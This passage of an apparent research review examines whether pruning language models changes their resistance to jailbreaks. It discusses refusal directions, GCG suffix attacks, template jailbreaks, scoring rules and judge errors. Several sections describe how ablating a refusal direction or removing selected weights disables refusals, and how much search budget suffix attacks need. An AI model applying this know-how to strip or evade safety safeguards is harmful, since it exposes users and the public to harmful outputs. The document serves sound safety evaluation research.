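### Attention within jailbreak prompts

Each attention layer contains several heads. For every token, a head divides a total of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and these shares determine how much information the token takes from each. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention:

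entropy = −Σ (share × ln share)

Attention split equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. Hasan and colleagues averaged the entropy over all prompts, layers and heads and found that it fell after pruning, which means attention became more concentrated. The fall was small (the scale of their chart ends at 0.035) and levelled off at 20% sparsity. Refusals dropped between 20% and 30% sparsity, so concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also pruned the layers that compute attention, so it would probably change somewhat on any text.

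Their second measure, IgnoreJailbreak, concerns where the attention goes. It starts from the tokens of the original harmful task and leaves out those of the template around it:

IgnoreJailbreak = attention from task tokens to task tokens / attention from task tokens to all tokens

Both sums run over all prompts, layers and heads. Each token's attention shares add up to 1, so the ratio is the average share of attention that stays within the task. The chart's scale runs from 2.6% to 3.3%, so the template still received nearly all the attention. The ratio rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did.

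That match is weak evidence, because it covers only four sparsity levels of one model. An unrelated quantity equally likely to peak at any of the four would match one time in four. The ratio also counts the attention a token gives to itself, so it could rise without the model connecting the words of the task any better. And it ignores the tokens at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. A much stronger test would use the 2,250 prompts to check whether one model refuses prompts with a high ratio more often than other prompts with the same template.

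### Perplexity on the templates

In the third analysis, the researchers compared the perplexity of each bare task with the average perplexity of its ten template versions. When a bare task had about the same perplexity under the dense model and the 20% sparse model, its template versions had higher average perplexity under the sparse model. The researchers conclude that the sparse model is better at detecting artificial language.

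However, pruning makes most text slightly less predictable to the model. At this sparsity, perplexity on WikiText rose by 3.1%. The template prompts had perplexities between 22 and 28, so the same relative rise would take a typical prompt from 25 to about 25.8. Only a rise clearly above 0.8 would suggest that pruning affects jailbreak templates more than ordinary text. The paper shows the rise for templates in a chart but doesn't state its size or compare it with the general rise.

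Even a large gap would not establish a connection to refusals, because a model can comply with a prompt to which it assigns a very low probability. Hasan and colleagues mention that adversarial suffixes tend to be so improbable that some defences detect them by their perplexity. Yet GCG succeeded as often against the 20% sparse model as against the dense one.

### Pruned linear regression

The fourth analysis tests whether Wanda can act as a regulariser in a much simpler setting, linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. If the data are noisy, a small estimated weight may be mostly noise, and setting it to zero can improve predictions on new data.

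Hasan and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with strongly correlated inputs, fitted the weights by least squares and removed the 30% with the lowest Wanda scores. They then compared the squared error of the full and pruned models on new data, averaged over 60 trials. They varied the number of inputs, the noise and the correlation, which gave twelve settings. These are the changes in error after pruning, in per cent:

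| Inputs | Low noise, higher correlation | Low noise, lower correlation | High noise, higher correlation | High noise, lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.0 | −0.9 | +2.4 | −0.2 |
| 200 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | −0.3 | −0.03 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

The error fell in eleven settings, but by less than 1% in eight of them. Nine of the reductions have p-values below 0.05, but the two larger reductions with 1,000 inputs do not. The error rose in one setting, by more than it fell in any other. The test data came from the same random process as the training data, so there was no domain shift, although the paper describes the result as better generalisation across domain shifts. Jailbreak templates, by contrast, matter because they differ from the prompts used in safety training.

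The reported errors are also much higher than the described setup should produce. For least squares with random inputs of this kind, d inputs, n examples and noise variance σ², the expected squared error on new data is:

σ² × (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

With 20 inputs and low noise, that is 0.04 × (1 + 20/979), or about 0.041, but the paper reports 1.48. The simulation must have differed from its description, so the small gains are hard to interpret.

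### The precedent from image models

The idea that pruning regularises a network comes from earlier work on images. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, found that pruning's regularising effect helps a network generalise when some of its training labels are wrong. In their experiments, pruning was part of training, so the network could adjust to the missing weights and avoid memorising the wrong labels. Wanda prunes a finished model without retraining it, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly.

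According to Hasan and colleagues, earlier studies of deliberate attacks on compressed models had conflicting results, which seem to depend on the compression method and how it is implemented. They cite a 2023 review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*.

### Weaker role-play or a readiness to refuse

In the first version of Hasan and colleagues' paper, pruning to 20% raised refusals more for the simple templates CHARACTER and KEVIN than for the complex GAME and TOMNJERRY. If pruned models refused more because they lost track of elaborate templates, the complex ones should have shown the larger gains. The comparison doesn't rule out that explanation, though, because the paper's scoring rule counts useless answers as jailbreaks.

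Researchers can easily make a model more likely to refuse in general by adding a refusal direction to its activations while it runs. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with several such directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in parallel. If pruning moved activations slightly along such a direction, Hasan and colleagues' main experiment would show greater resistance to jailbreaks, and a test on harmless prompts would show more refusals.

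Removing weights can also make a model more cautious. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes models from which researchers removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, chosen for their role in harmful answers. The models refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. The researchers infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusals. Removing random weights of similar size did not reproduce the main effect.

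This suggests another possible explanation for the gain, though nobody seems to have tested it. When calibrated on web text, Wanda may undervalue the weights behind harmful answers as well as those behind refusals, because such text presumably contains few examples of a chat assistant giving harmful answers. Ordinary pruning could then remove some of each, and the model would refuse more or less often depending on which loss had the larger effect. Counting how many weights of each kind Wanda removes from Llama-2 Chat at 20 and 30% sparsity would test this.

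### The refusal direction after pruning

The best direct evidence for damage comes from Chhabra and Khalili's *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They pruned Llama-2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B to 50% sparsity and calculated a new refusal direction for each pruned model. A single direction still controlled refusal. In the pruned Llama-2 models, removing that direction from the activations made harmful requests succeed much more often, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They report similar results for Llama 3.

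However, the direction itself had changed. The table gives its cosine similarity to the dense model's direction (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) and the success of three kinds of request on AdvBench. One Wanda version used refusals as calibration data, and the other used ordinary instructions without safety-related examples.

| Version | Similarity | Plain requests answered (%) | Suffix attacks succeeding (%) | Decoding attacks succeeding (%) |
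|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | | 16 | 9 | 27 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 | 26 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on instructions | 0.54 | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Llama 3, dense | | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3, Wanda on refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3, Wanda on instructions | 0.90 | 4 | 13 | 12 |

The attack results fit the damage explanation well. Magnitude pruning was the most harmful, and calibrating on refusals preserved resistance better than calibrating on instructions. Suffix attacks on Llama-2 succeeded more than twice as often after pruning calibrated on ordinary instructions, although the model answered hardly any more plain requests than before.

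The similarities only partly support the link Chhabra and Khalili draw between the changed direction and the loss of safety. Quantised models fit it, as their directions barely moved (at least 0.99). But with Wanda, the version whose direction stayed closer to the original was the less safe one in both models. Part of the apparent change also comes from the method, which picks the layer and token position where the direction works best. Among the pruned models, only Llama 3 with instruction calibration had its best direction at the same layer and position as the dense model, and its similarity was 0.90. The lower figures compare directions from different places.

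Repairing the damage partly helps. Chhabra and Khalili adjusted one layer to strengthen the original direction. This cut the success rate of suffix attacks on the instruction-calibrated Llama-2 by 41% in relative terms and barely changed standard benchmark scores. They don't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, but steering experiments suggest that these refusals would rise too. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restored a small number of safety-critical neurons in pruned vision-language models and generally recovered over 27% of the lost safety. That supports the damage explanation, but most of the loss could remain after the repair.

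Removing whole layers, a form of structured pruning, does more obvious harm. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model family. After one form of recovery training without safety examples, a Qwen model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 51% before pruning. Both rates fell, so a loss of safety can also be part of a general shift, in this case towards answering.

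### Attention layers and MLP layers

Wei and colleagues measured how much the weights important for refusals overlap with those important for ordinary instructions. In each layer of Llama-2 Chat 7B, they ranked the weights by importance for each purpose, took the top 5% from each ranking, and calculated the Jaccard index (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either). The index would be about 0.026 for two random sets of this size and 0.33 for sets that shared half their weights. The overlap was larger in attention layers than in MLP layers. A second comparison, based on the main directions in each layer's output, gave the same result.

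This could explain why attention-only pruning preserved or improved refusal in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, although nobody has tested the connection. If the attention weights that refusal depends on also matter for ordinary text, Wanda would score them highly and keep them. More of the refusal weights in the MLP layers would be unimportant for ordinary text, so Wanda would be more likely to remove them.

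This inference has several problems. It explains why refusals might survive attention-only pruning but not why they would increase. The overlap concerns the top 5% of weights, while pruning to 20% sparsity removes the bottom fifth, and a weight can easily be in neither group. Wei and colleagues also ranked the weights by gradients rather than Wanda scores. At 30% sparsity, attention-only pruning left Llama-2 with fewer refusals than before, which is hard to explain if the refusal weights in its attention layers were well protected.

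### Evidence that refusal is distributed

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about explanations based on particular layers. The study used LLaVA-1.6 13B, which combines an image encoder with the language model Vicuna, and 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a similar harmless one.

They first used activation patching to find the components that matter most for refusal. They saved the model's activations on the harmless input, then copied one component's activations at a time into a run on the harmful input. They measured how far each change shifted the balance between words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that begin an answer, such as "Sure". The projector, which converts image data into a form the language model can use, had the largest effect (0.46), followed by the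 attention layers in blocks 13 and 14 (both 0.44) and the MLP layer in block 17 (0.37).

They then pruned selected components to 50% sparsity and counted coherent refusals:

| Components pruned to 50% | Coherent refusals (%) | Points lost per component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | |
| Projector only | 35.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 most critical | 32.5 | 0.22 |
| 30 at random, average of ten trials | 32.6 | 0.21 |
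| The other 51 | 27.7 | 0.22 |

Pruning the 30 supposedly critical components did no more harm than pruning 30 random ones. A random 30 of the 81 components would include about 11 of the critical ones, which weakens the comparison, but pruning the 51 non-critical components eliminated just as many refusals per component. The loss of refusals seems to depend on how many components lose weights and hardly at all on which ones. The projector may be an exception, though its 3.2 points correspond to only about 13 inputs.

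Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal relies on a pathway distributed across the middle and later layers, and that this pathway still works after limited pruning but not after heavy pruning throughout the model. If so, one would not expect attention-only pruning to preserve refusals just because the zeroed weights are all in the attention layers.

This is consistent with the targeted experiments, in which removing under 3% of Llama-2's weights disabled refusals, because those weights could be few but scattered across most layers. Wei and colleagues also examined entire attention heads. More than half of the 1,024 heads had activations that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the heads that did this best disabled refusals less effectively than removing individually selected weights.

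The methods also change a component in different ways. Patching replaces its whole output with that from another input, while Wanda removes half its weights and tries to leave the output nearly unchanged. A component can therefore be essential for refusal and still work after pruning. Wei and colleagues found that attention layers differ from MLP layers, which is in some tension with Elluru and colleagues' finding that the components they chose had no special role. But the comparison is limited because LLaVA refused only 39% of the harmful inputs before pruning and the 30 critical components included both kinds of layer. A better test would prune the attention layers and the MLP layers separately, removing the same number of weights from each.

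### Which internal features survive

The choice of pruning criterion also affects a model's internal representations. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared magnitude pruning with Wanda on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights (Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2). They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder on the dense model and another on the pruned model, then counted how many features matched.

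More features matched after Wanda than after magnitude pruning. At 30% sparsity, the shares were 67% and 52% for Gemma 3, and 79% and 21% for Gemma 2. Rare features matched much more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 pruned to 30% with Wanda, 85% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 35% of the most common fifth.

Refusal might survive pruning well if it depends on features that are rare in ordinary text, and Borobia and colleagues advise checking how often safety-relevant features activate. But they did not measure refusal, and their method of matching features between dense and pruned models may exaggerate how many survive. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1 to 4% of their features, but the comparisons between dense and pruned models appear to use the same starting point for both. A rare feature gets little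 training, so it may match simply because it stayed close to where it began.

Features that survive pruning are not necessarily important. When the researchers switched off individual features, those that had survived best affected the model's output no more than those that had survived worst, with differences of at most 1.2%. In Gemma 3, preserving more features also did not mean better general quality. At 20% sparsity, Wanda preserved 84% of features and magnitude pruning preserved 73%, but Wanda raised perplexity from the dense model's 64 to 286, while magnitude pruning raised it to 94.

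## How attacks and scoring rules change the answer

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether pruning made a model safer from the same set of responses, depending on how they score them. Heavy pruning leads to incoherent text, which dense models rarely produce, and scoring rules differ in whether they count such text as a successful attack. The choice of attack also matters, because a prompt optimised for the dense model may stop working after pruning even though a new one optimised for the pruned model would work just as well.

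### Refusals, incoherent text and harmful answers

Suppose each response to a harmful request is either a coherent refusal, incoherent text, or coherent harmful compliance. If R, F and C are their shares of all responses, then:

R + F + C = 1

In a dense model F is usually close to zero, so a fall in R means an equal rise in C. In a heavily pruned model, R and C can fall together. An attack's success rate can then mean several things:

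- the share of responses that aren't refusals, 1 − R, which equals F + C
- the share of responses that are harmful, C
- the share of coherent responses that are harmful, C / (R + C)

Studies of pruned models have used different rules:

| Study | What counts against the model | How incoherent text usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Any response the judge doesn't label Refused | Successful attack |
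| Wei and colleagues | A response without typical refusal phrases | Successful attack |
| Li and colleagues | A response that Llama Guard 2 labels unsafe | Safe |
| Egashira and colleagues | A harmfulness rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 | Safe |
| Xu and colleagues | Text that a classifier rates as toxic | Safe |
| Elluru and colleagues | A coherent harmful response | Separate category |

### One pruned model, opposite conclusions

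Elluru and colleagues sorted responses this way for LLaVA-1.6 13B, the vision-language model in which they looked for the components responsible for refusal. They pruned it with Wanda, apparently in the projector and in every attention and MLP layer of the language model, and gave it 420 harmful inputs. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent. The table gives their results for R, F and C in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from those results.

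| Sparsity | R | F | C | 1 − R | C / (R + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| 30% | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 78.0 | 71.8 |

Between 30 and 50% sparsity, the model became safer by one measure and less safe by two others. Harmful compliance fell by 8.3 points, but the share of responses that weren't refusals rose from 68.3% to 78.0%, and compliance among coherent responses rose from about 67% to 72%. At 50% sparsity, the rate of harmful answers was 4.9 points lower than in the dense model, and the refusal rate was 17 points lower. With 420 inputs, the margin of error on such differences is roughly 6.6 points, so chance could explain the drop in harmful answers but not the drop in refusals.

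We can't know what the model would have done with the requests that led to incoherent text. Its compliance rate would be 56% if it had refused all of them and 78% if it had answered all of them, and the dense model's 61% lies between these limits. The last column is calculated as if the incoherent responses would have split between answers and refusals in the same proportion as the coherent ones, which could be wrong if some kinds of request cause incoherence more often.

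The best measure depends on the purpose. C measures how much harmful material one attempt produces, and R how often the model still refuses properly. C / (R + C) is closer to the risk from a persistent attacker, who can discard a garbled response and try again.

These figures are less certain because the paper defines failures inconsistently. Its main text counts any incoherent output as a failure, but an appendix counts only incoherent refusals and treats everything else that isn't a genuine refusal as compliance. Under the appendix's definition, genuine and incoherent refusals together rose from 39% of responses in the dense model to 44% at 50% sparsity, so a search for refusal phrases might have made the pruned model look safer. The last column would also include some incoherent answers.

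The inputs also make the dense model look less safe than it may be. In 150 of the 420 inputs, a harmful image comes with a neutral question, such as a request to describe the picture, and the model typically answers. If it answered all 150, it refused about 61% of the other 270. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a text-only model such as Llama-2 Chat would refuse, but the same scoring problem arises with any model that produces incoherent text after pruning.

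### What the scoring rules imply for the disputed results

Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successful attacks, so incoherent answers can't explain the gain they found at 20% sparsity, but over-refusal still could. The same rule makes the decline at 30% harder to interpret. In LLaVA, refusals fell by 7.3 points at 30% sparsity, and about half of that drop became harmful compliance while the rest became incoherent text. The 2024 paper's charts show only refusals, so the split for Llama-2 is unknown.

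The scoring rule that Wei and colleagues used also tends to make damaged models look less resistant than they are, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain the slight gain in resistance they saw after removing the weights that mattered least for refusals.

Llama Guard has the opposite bias if it labels incoherent text as safe, as the toxicity classifiers used by Xu and colleagues did. Incoherent responses might then explain the 5.6-point gain in safe responses that Li and colleagues found for Llama-2 Chat pruned with Wanda. LLaVA's share of incoherent responses at 50% sparsity was about four times that gain. But Li and colleagues also found that only 1.7% of Vicuna's responses counted as safe after the same pruning, so at most 1.7% can have been incoherent if Llama Guard labels such text as safe. Incoherence could explain Llama-2's whole gain only if pruning made Llama-2 much less coherent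 than Vicuna.

Graded scores account for the quality of harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* scores responses from 0 to 1 based on willingness to comply and on how specific and relevant the information is. Suppose refusals score zero, and a dense model complies with 60% of harmful requests, with those answers averaging 0.9. Its overall score is 0.54. A pruned model that complies with 70% but whose answers average only 0.6 has an overall score of 0.42. The pruned model refuses fewer requests, but its score is lower because its harmful answers are less useful.

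Scoring rules also differ in how they treat warnings. In the KEVIN example from the 2024 experiment, the dense model warned that combining substances can be dangerous and illegal, then suggested combinations. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) would class this as an answer, because its instructions don't count a disclaimer followed by harmful content as a refusal. A keyword search that includes cautionary language might class it as a refusal. If pruning changed only how often a model adds warnings, the measured refusal rate could change while the harmful content stayed the same.

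### When one score combines several kinds of safety

A combined safety score can hide opposite changes in its parts. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT at default settings. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and the avoidance of exaggerated caution. They divide the pruned model's result on each part by the dense model's and average the ratios, so 100 means no overall change:

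score = 100 × (jailbreak ratio + misuse ratio + caution ratio) / 3

With ratios of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7, the score would be 100, even though the model resisted jailbreaks better and refused many more harmless requests. The table shows the reported safety scores beside accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Version | Llama 3.1 safety | Llama 3.1 GSM8K (%) | Qwen2.5 safety | Qwen2.5 GSM8K (%) |
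|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 76.8 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 100.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 4.4 | 89.3 | 39.4 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 100.9 | 36.9 | 78.3 | 74.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 9.3 | 92.3 | 41.9 |

After unstructured pruning, Llama 3.1 lost half or more of its mathematics accuracy, but its safety score was almost unchanged. Qwen2.5 kept most of its accuracy, but its safety score fell by over 20 points. With the 2:4 pattern, Qwen2.5 lost much more accuracy but scored higher on safety than after unstructured pruning. Damaged models may have scored well because some of their incoherent responses counted as safe, or because they refused more often. The combined score doesn't separate these effects from a real gain in jailbreak resistance.

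Von Rad and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (−0.04) between safety and retained performance across 17 compressed models, including quantised and distilled ones. Good benchmark results after pruning are therefore a poor guide to safety, although one would also expect a weak correlation from a score that mixes several behaviours.

### Judges that may misread pruned models

Automatic judges can also make different errors on dense and pruned models. von Rad and colleagues checked their judges against human labels on 200 examples. GPT-4o matched the labels in 97% of cases, and a smaller classifier of harmful responses matched them in 91%. These errors can create a false difference between the two models if pruning changes how the model writes. Suppose both versions give harmful answers to 60% of requests, but the judge detects 90% of those from the dense model and 80% of the rougher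 ones from the pruned model. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 54% and 48%, so pruning would appear to reduce harmful answers by six percentage points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that changes in the attack, the model or the data can make judges less reliable. It cites earlier findings that improbable suffixes can confuse a judge and that judges can give more weight to a response's completeness, politeness and formatting than to its safety. Pruning tends to affect these same features. Hasan and colleagues reduced this risk by including responses from both pruned and dense models in their judge's training and validation examples. A judge that has been checked only on dense models also needs to be checked on pruned ones.

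### Fixed templates and the best available template

Neither the dense nor the pruned model has an obvious advantage against fixed jailbreak templates. But an average over templates doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who can try them all and keep the most effective one.

In the first version of the 2024 paper, GAME was the most effective template against Llama-2 Chat at every sparsity level. Pruning to 20% sparsity raised the average refusal rate across all templates, but the refusal rate for GAME prompts fell by four points. That drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pruning to 20% helped against GAME, and at 30% the model was clearly less likely to refuse GAME prompts.

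### Why reused suffixes can overstate resistance

If researchers compute a GCG suffix on the dense model and reuse it after pruning, the dense model faces an attack designed for it and the pruned model faces one designed for another model. The measured gain in resistance then has two parts:

measured gain = (D − P_new) + (P_new − P_reused)

D is the attack success rate on the dense model, P_new is the rate on the pruned model with newly optimised suffixes, and P_reused is the rate on the pruned model with the suffixes optimised on the dense model. With reused suffixes, the apparent gain in resistance is D − P_reused, which equals (D − P_new) + (P_new − P_reused). The first term is the real gain. The second comes only from the poor fit of the old suffixes, and it can't be negative if the new search is at least as good as reusing them. If D and P_new are both 40% but P_reused is 15%, the measured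 success rate falls by 25 percentage points even though the pruned model is no more resistant.

Wei and colleagues reused three suffixes to save computation. They acknowledge that these may not transfer directly to a modified model, and suggest this as a reason their suffix results varied after they removed weights that were unimportant for refusals.

If an old suffix succeeds more often after pruning, the model has become more vulnerable to that suffix, and a new search could only find one that works as well or better. A drop in success is harder to interpret, because a new search might find a suffix that works better. The large rise in successful suffix attacks after Wei and colleagues removed refusal weights is therefore stronger evidence than the small reductions they saw in other pruned models.

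Older work on image classifiers supports the distinction. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (2022) reports that pruned networks resisted attacks computed on their own dense versions but were not robust enough for the pruning to count as a defence. Unlike ordinary pruning, its method removed weights chosen for their role in successful attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested attacks computed on one network, ResNet50, on dense and pruned versions of other networks, and found that pruning made no significant difference. Neither version had been used to compute the attacks, so the dense model was not at a disadvantage.

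A similar control would work for language models. Researchers could compute suffixes on a third model and try them on the dense and pruned versions of the model they want to test. This would take less compute than a new search for every pruned version, but it would measure resistance only to transferred attacks.

The loss of fit may also grow with sparsity. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) examines attacks on text classification computed with pruned copies of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. Moderate pruning sometimes made the attacks transfer better, but aggressive pruning substantially weakened transfer. These copies were pruned by removing whole neurons, and the attacks went from a pruned model to a full one, so the result may not hold for attacks that go from a full model to a pruned one. If it does, reused suffixes would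 make a model look more resistant as sparsity rises, even if its resistance stays the same.

### Fresh searches can also fail

Hasan and colleagues avoided the transfer problem in their small GCG test by optimising a new suffix for each pruned model. But they limited the search to 500 steps per request for every model, so a model may seem resistant even though a longer search or a different starting point would have succeeded.

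*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) shows how much an attack's settings can matter. It tests whether defences can keep a model from saying "purple", a much simpler goal than preventing harmful answers. Breaking some defended models required suffixes of 100 to 300 tokens and up to 3,000 steps, and one successful setup started from a handwritten instruction instead of a row of exclamation marks. Finding one suffix took an average of 12 hours on an A100 data-centre processor.

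A fixed search budget is fair if the search is about equally hard on every version of the model. Pruning could make the search easier or harder by altering the gradients GCG follows. The jump from no successes at 30% sparsity to four at 40% in the 2024 test could therefore reflect a change in search difficulty as well as chance. To check, researchers could run several searches from different starting points, including the suffix that worked on the dense model, and increase the number of steps until success rates stop rising.

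### Requests the model nearly always refuses

A model that already refuses almost everything has little room to improve, so a real effect can disappear on an easy test. The odds of refusal, or refusals divided by non-refusals, make different tests easier to compare. The gain from all-layer pruning to 20% in the first version of the 2024 experiment multiplied the odds by about 1.33:

(68.9 / 31.1) / (62.5 / 37.5) ≈ 1.33

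The dense model failed to refuse only 21 of the 5,720 AdvBench prompts. If the odds of refusal rose as much as in the main experiment, that number would fall to about 16. At 20% sparsity, the model failed to refuse 14. The AdvBench result is thus compatible with both the gain in the main experiment and no gain.

Models that rarely refuse have the opposite problem. If pruning multiplied the odds by 1.33 in the Vicuna model that gave 5.4% safe responses, the share would rise only to 7.1%. The same change in odds adds the most percentage points when the starting rate is near 50%. This weakens Hasan and colleagues' inference that safer models benefit more from pruning, since part of Llama-2's larger gain could come from its starting rate. A better comparison would use requests that each dense model refuses about half the time.

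### System prompts and repeated attempts

The three tests that Wei and colleagues used differ in more than the attack:

| Test | Responses per request | System prompt | Markers around the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suffix attack | 1 | No | Yes |
| Decoding attack | 5 | No | No |

The system prompt can make a large difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding a safety prompt raised the dense Llama-2's share of safe responses by 20.6 points, far more than pruning raised it without a safety prompt. When a pruned model refuses plain requests with a system prompt but complies with suffix attacks without one, the missing prompt may explain part of the gap. Testing plain requests without a system prompt would separate the prompt's effect from the suffix's. Comparing the dense and pruned models within one test is safer because both then have the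 same prompt.

Repeated attempts magnify small weaknesses. In the decoding test, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and one harmful response out of five was enough for success. If a model complies with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If p rose from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one successful jailbreak in five independent responses would rise from 9.6% to 22.6%. A pruned model could therefore look almost unchanged when tested with one response per request, but much less safe with five.

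The result also depends on how the chance of compliance varies across requests. If every request has a 10% chance of compliance, five attempts succeed 41% of the time. If the model always answers one request in ten and never answers the rest, five attempts succeed only 10% of the time. Both models comply with 10% of requests on a single attempt, so pruning could raise the five-attempt success rate just by making responses less predictable.

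*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats refusal as a probability for each prompt. Its starting assumption gives more weight to probabilities near zero and one, since models usually refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. Testing each prompt only once can't show whether pruning made a model that almost always refused a prompt fail to refuse it 5% of the time.

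Repeated attempts make incoherent text a bigger problem if researchers count every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. If 5% of a pruned model's responses are garbled and contain no refusal phrase, five attempts per request would produce at least one apparent success for 22.6% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

### Harmless prompts as a control

The three vision-language benchmarks that Li and colleagues used contain no harmless requests, so a higher share of safe responses on them could reflect over-refusal. Elluru and colleagues paired every harmful input with a harmless one, but they used the harmless inputs to locate components and reported the three kinds of response only for the harmful inputs. Running the pruned models on those harmless inputs would supply the missing rates.

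Existing benchmarks can provide this control for text models. JailbreakBench measures refusals of both harmful and clearly harmless prompts. *Safety Mid-Training* measures over-refusal on XSTest, using a judge that counts refusals of its harmless requests as errors.

The size of the control matters because a general shift towards refusing might be small. If the dense Llama-2 refused 10% of harmless prompts and pruning multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.33 for every kind of request, the pruned model would refuse 12.9% of them. With 100 harmless prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, far too large to detect a change of 2.9 points. With 2,250 prompts, made by putting 225 harmless tasks into each of the ten templates, the margin would be about 2 points, or somewhat more because the prompts would not be independent.
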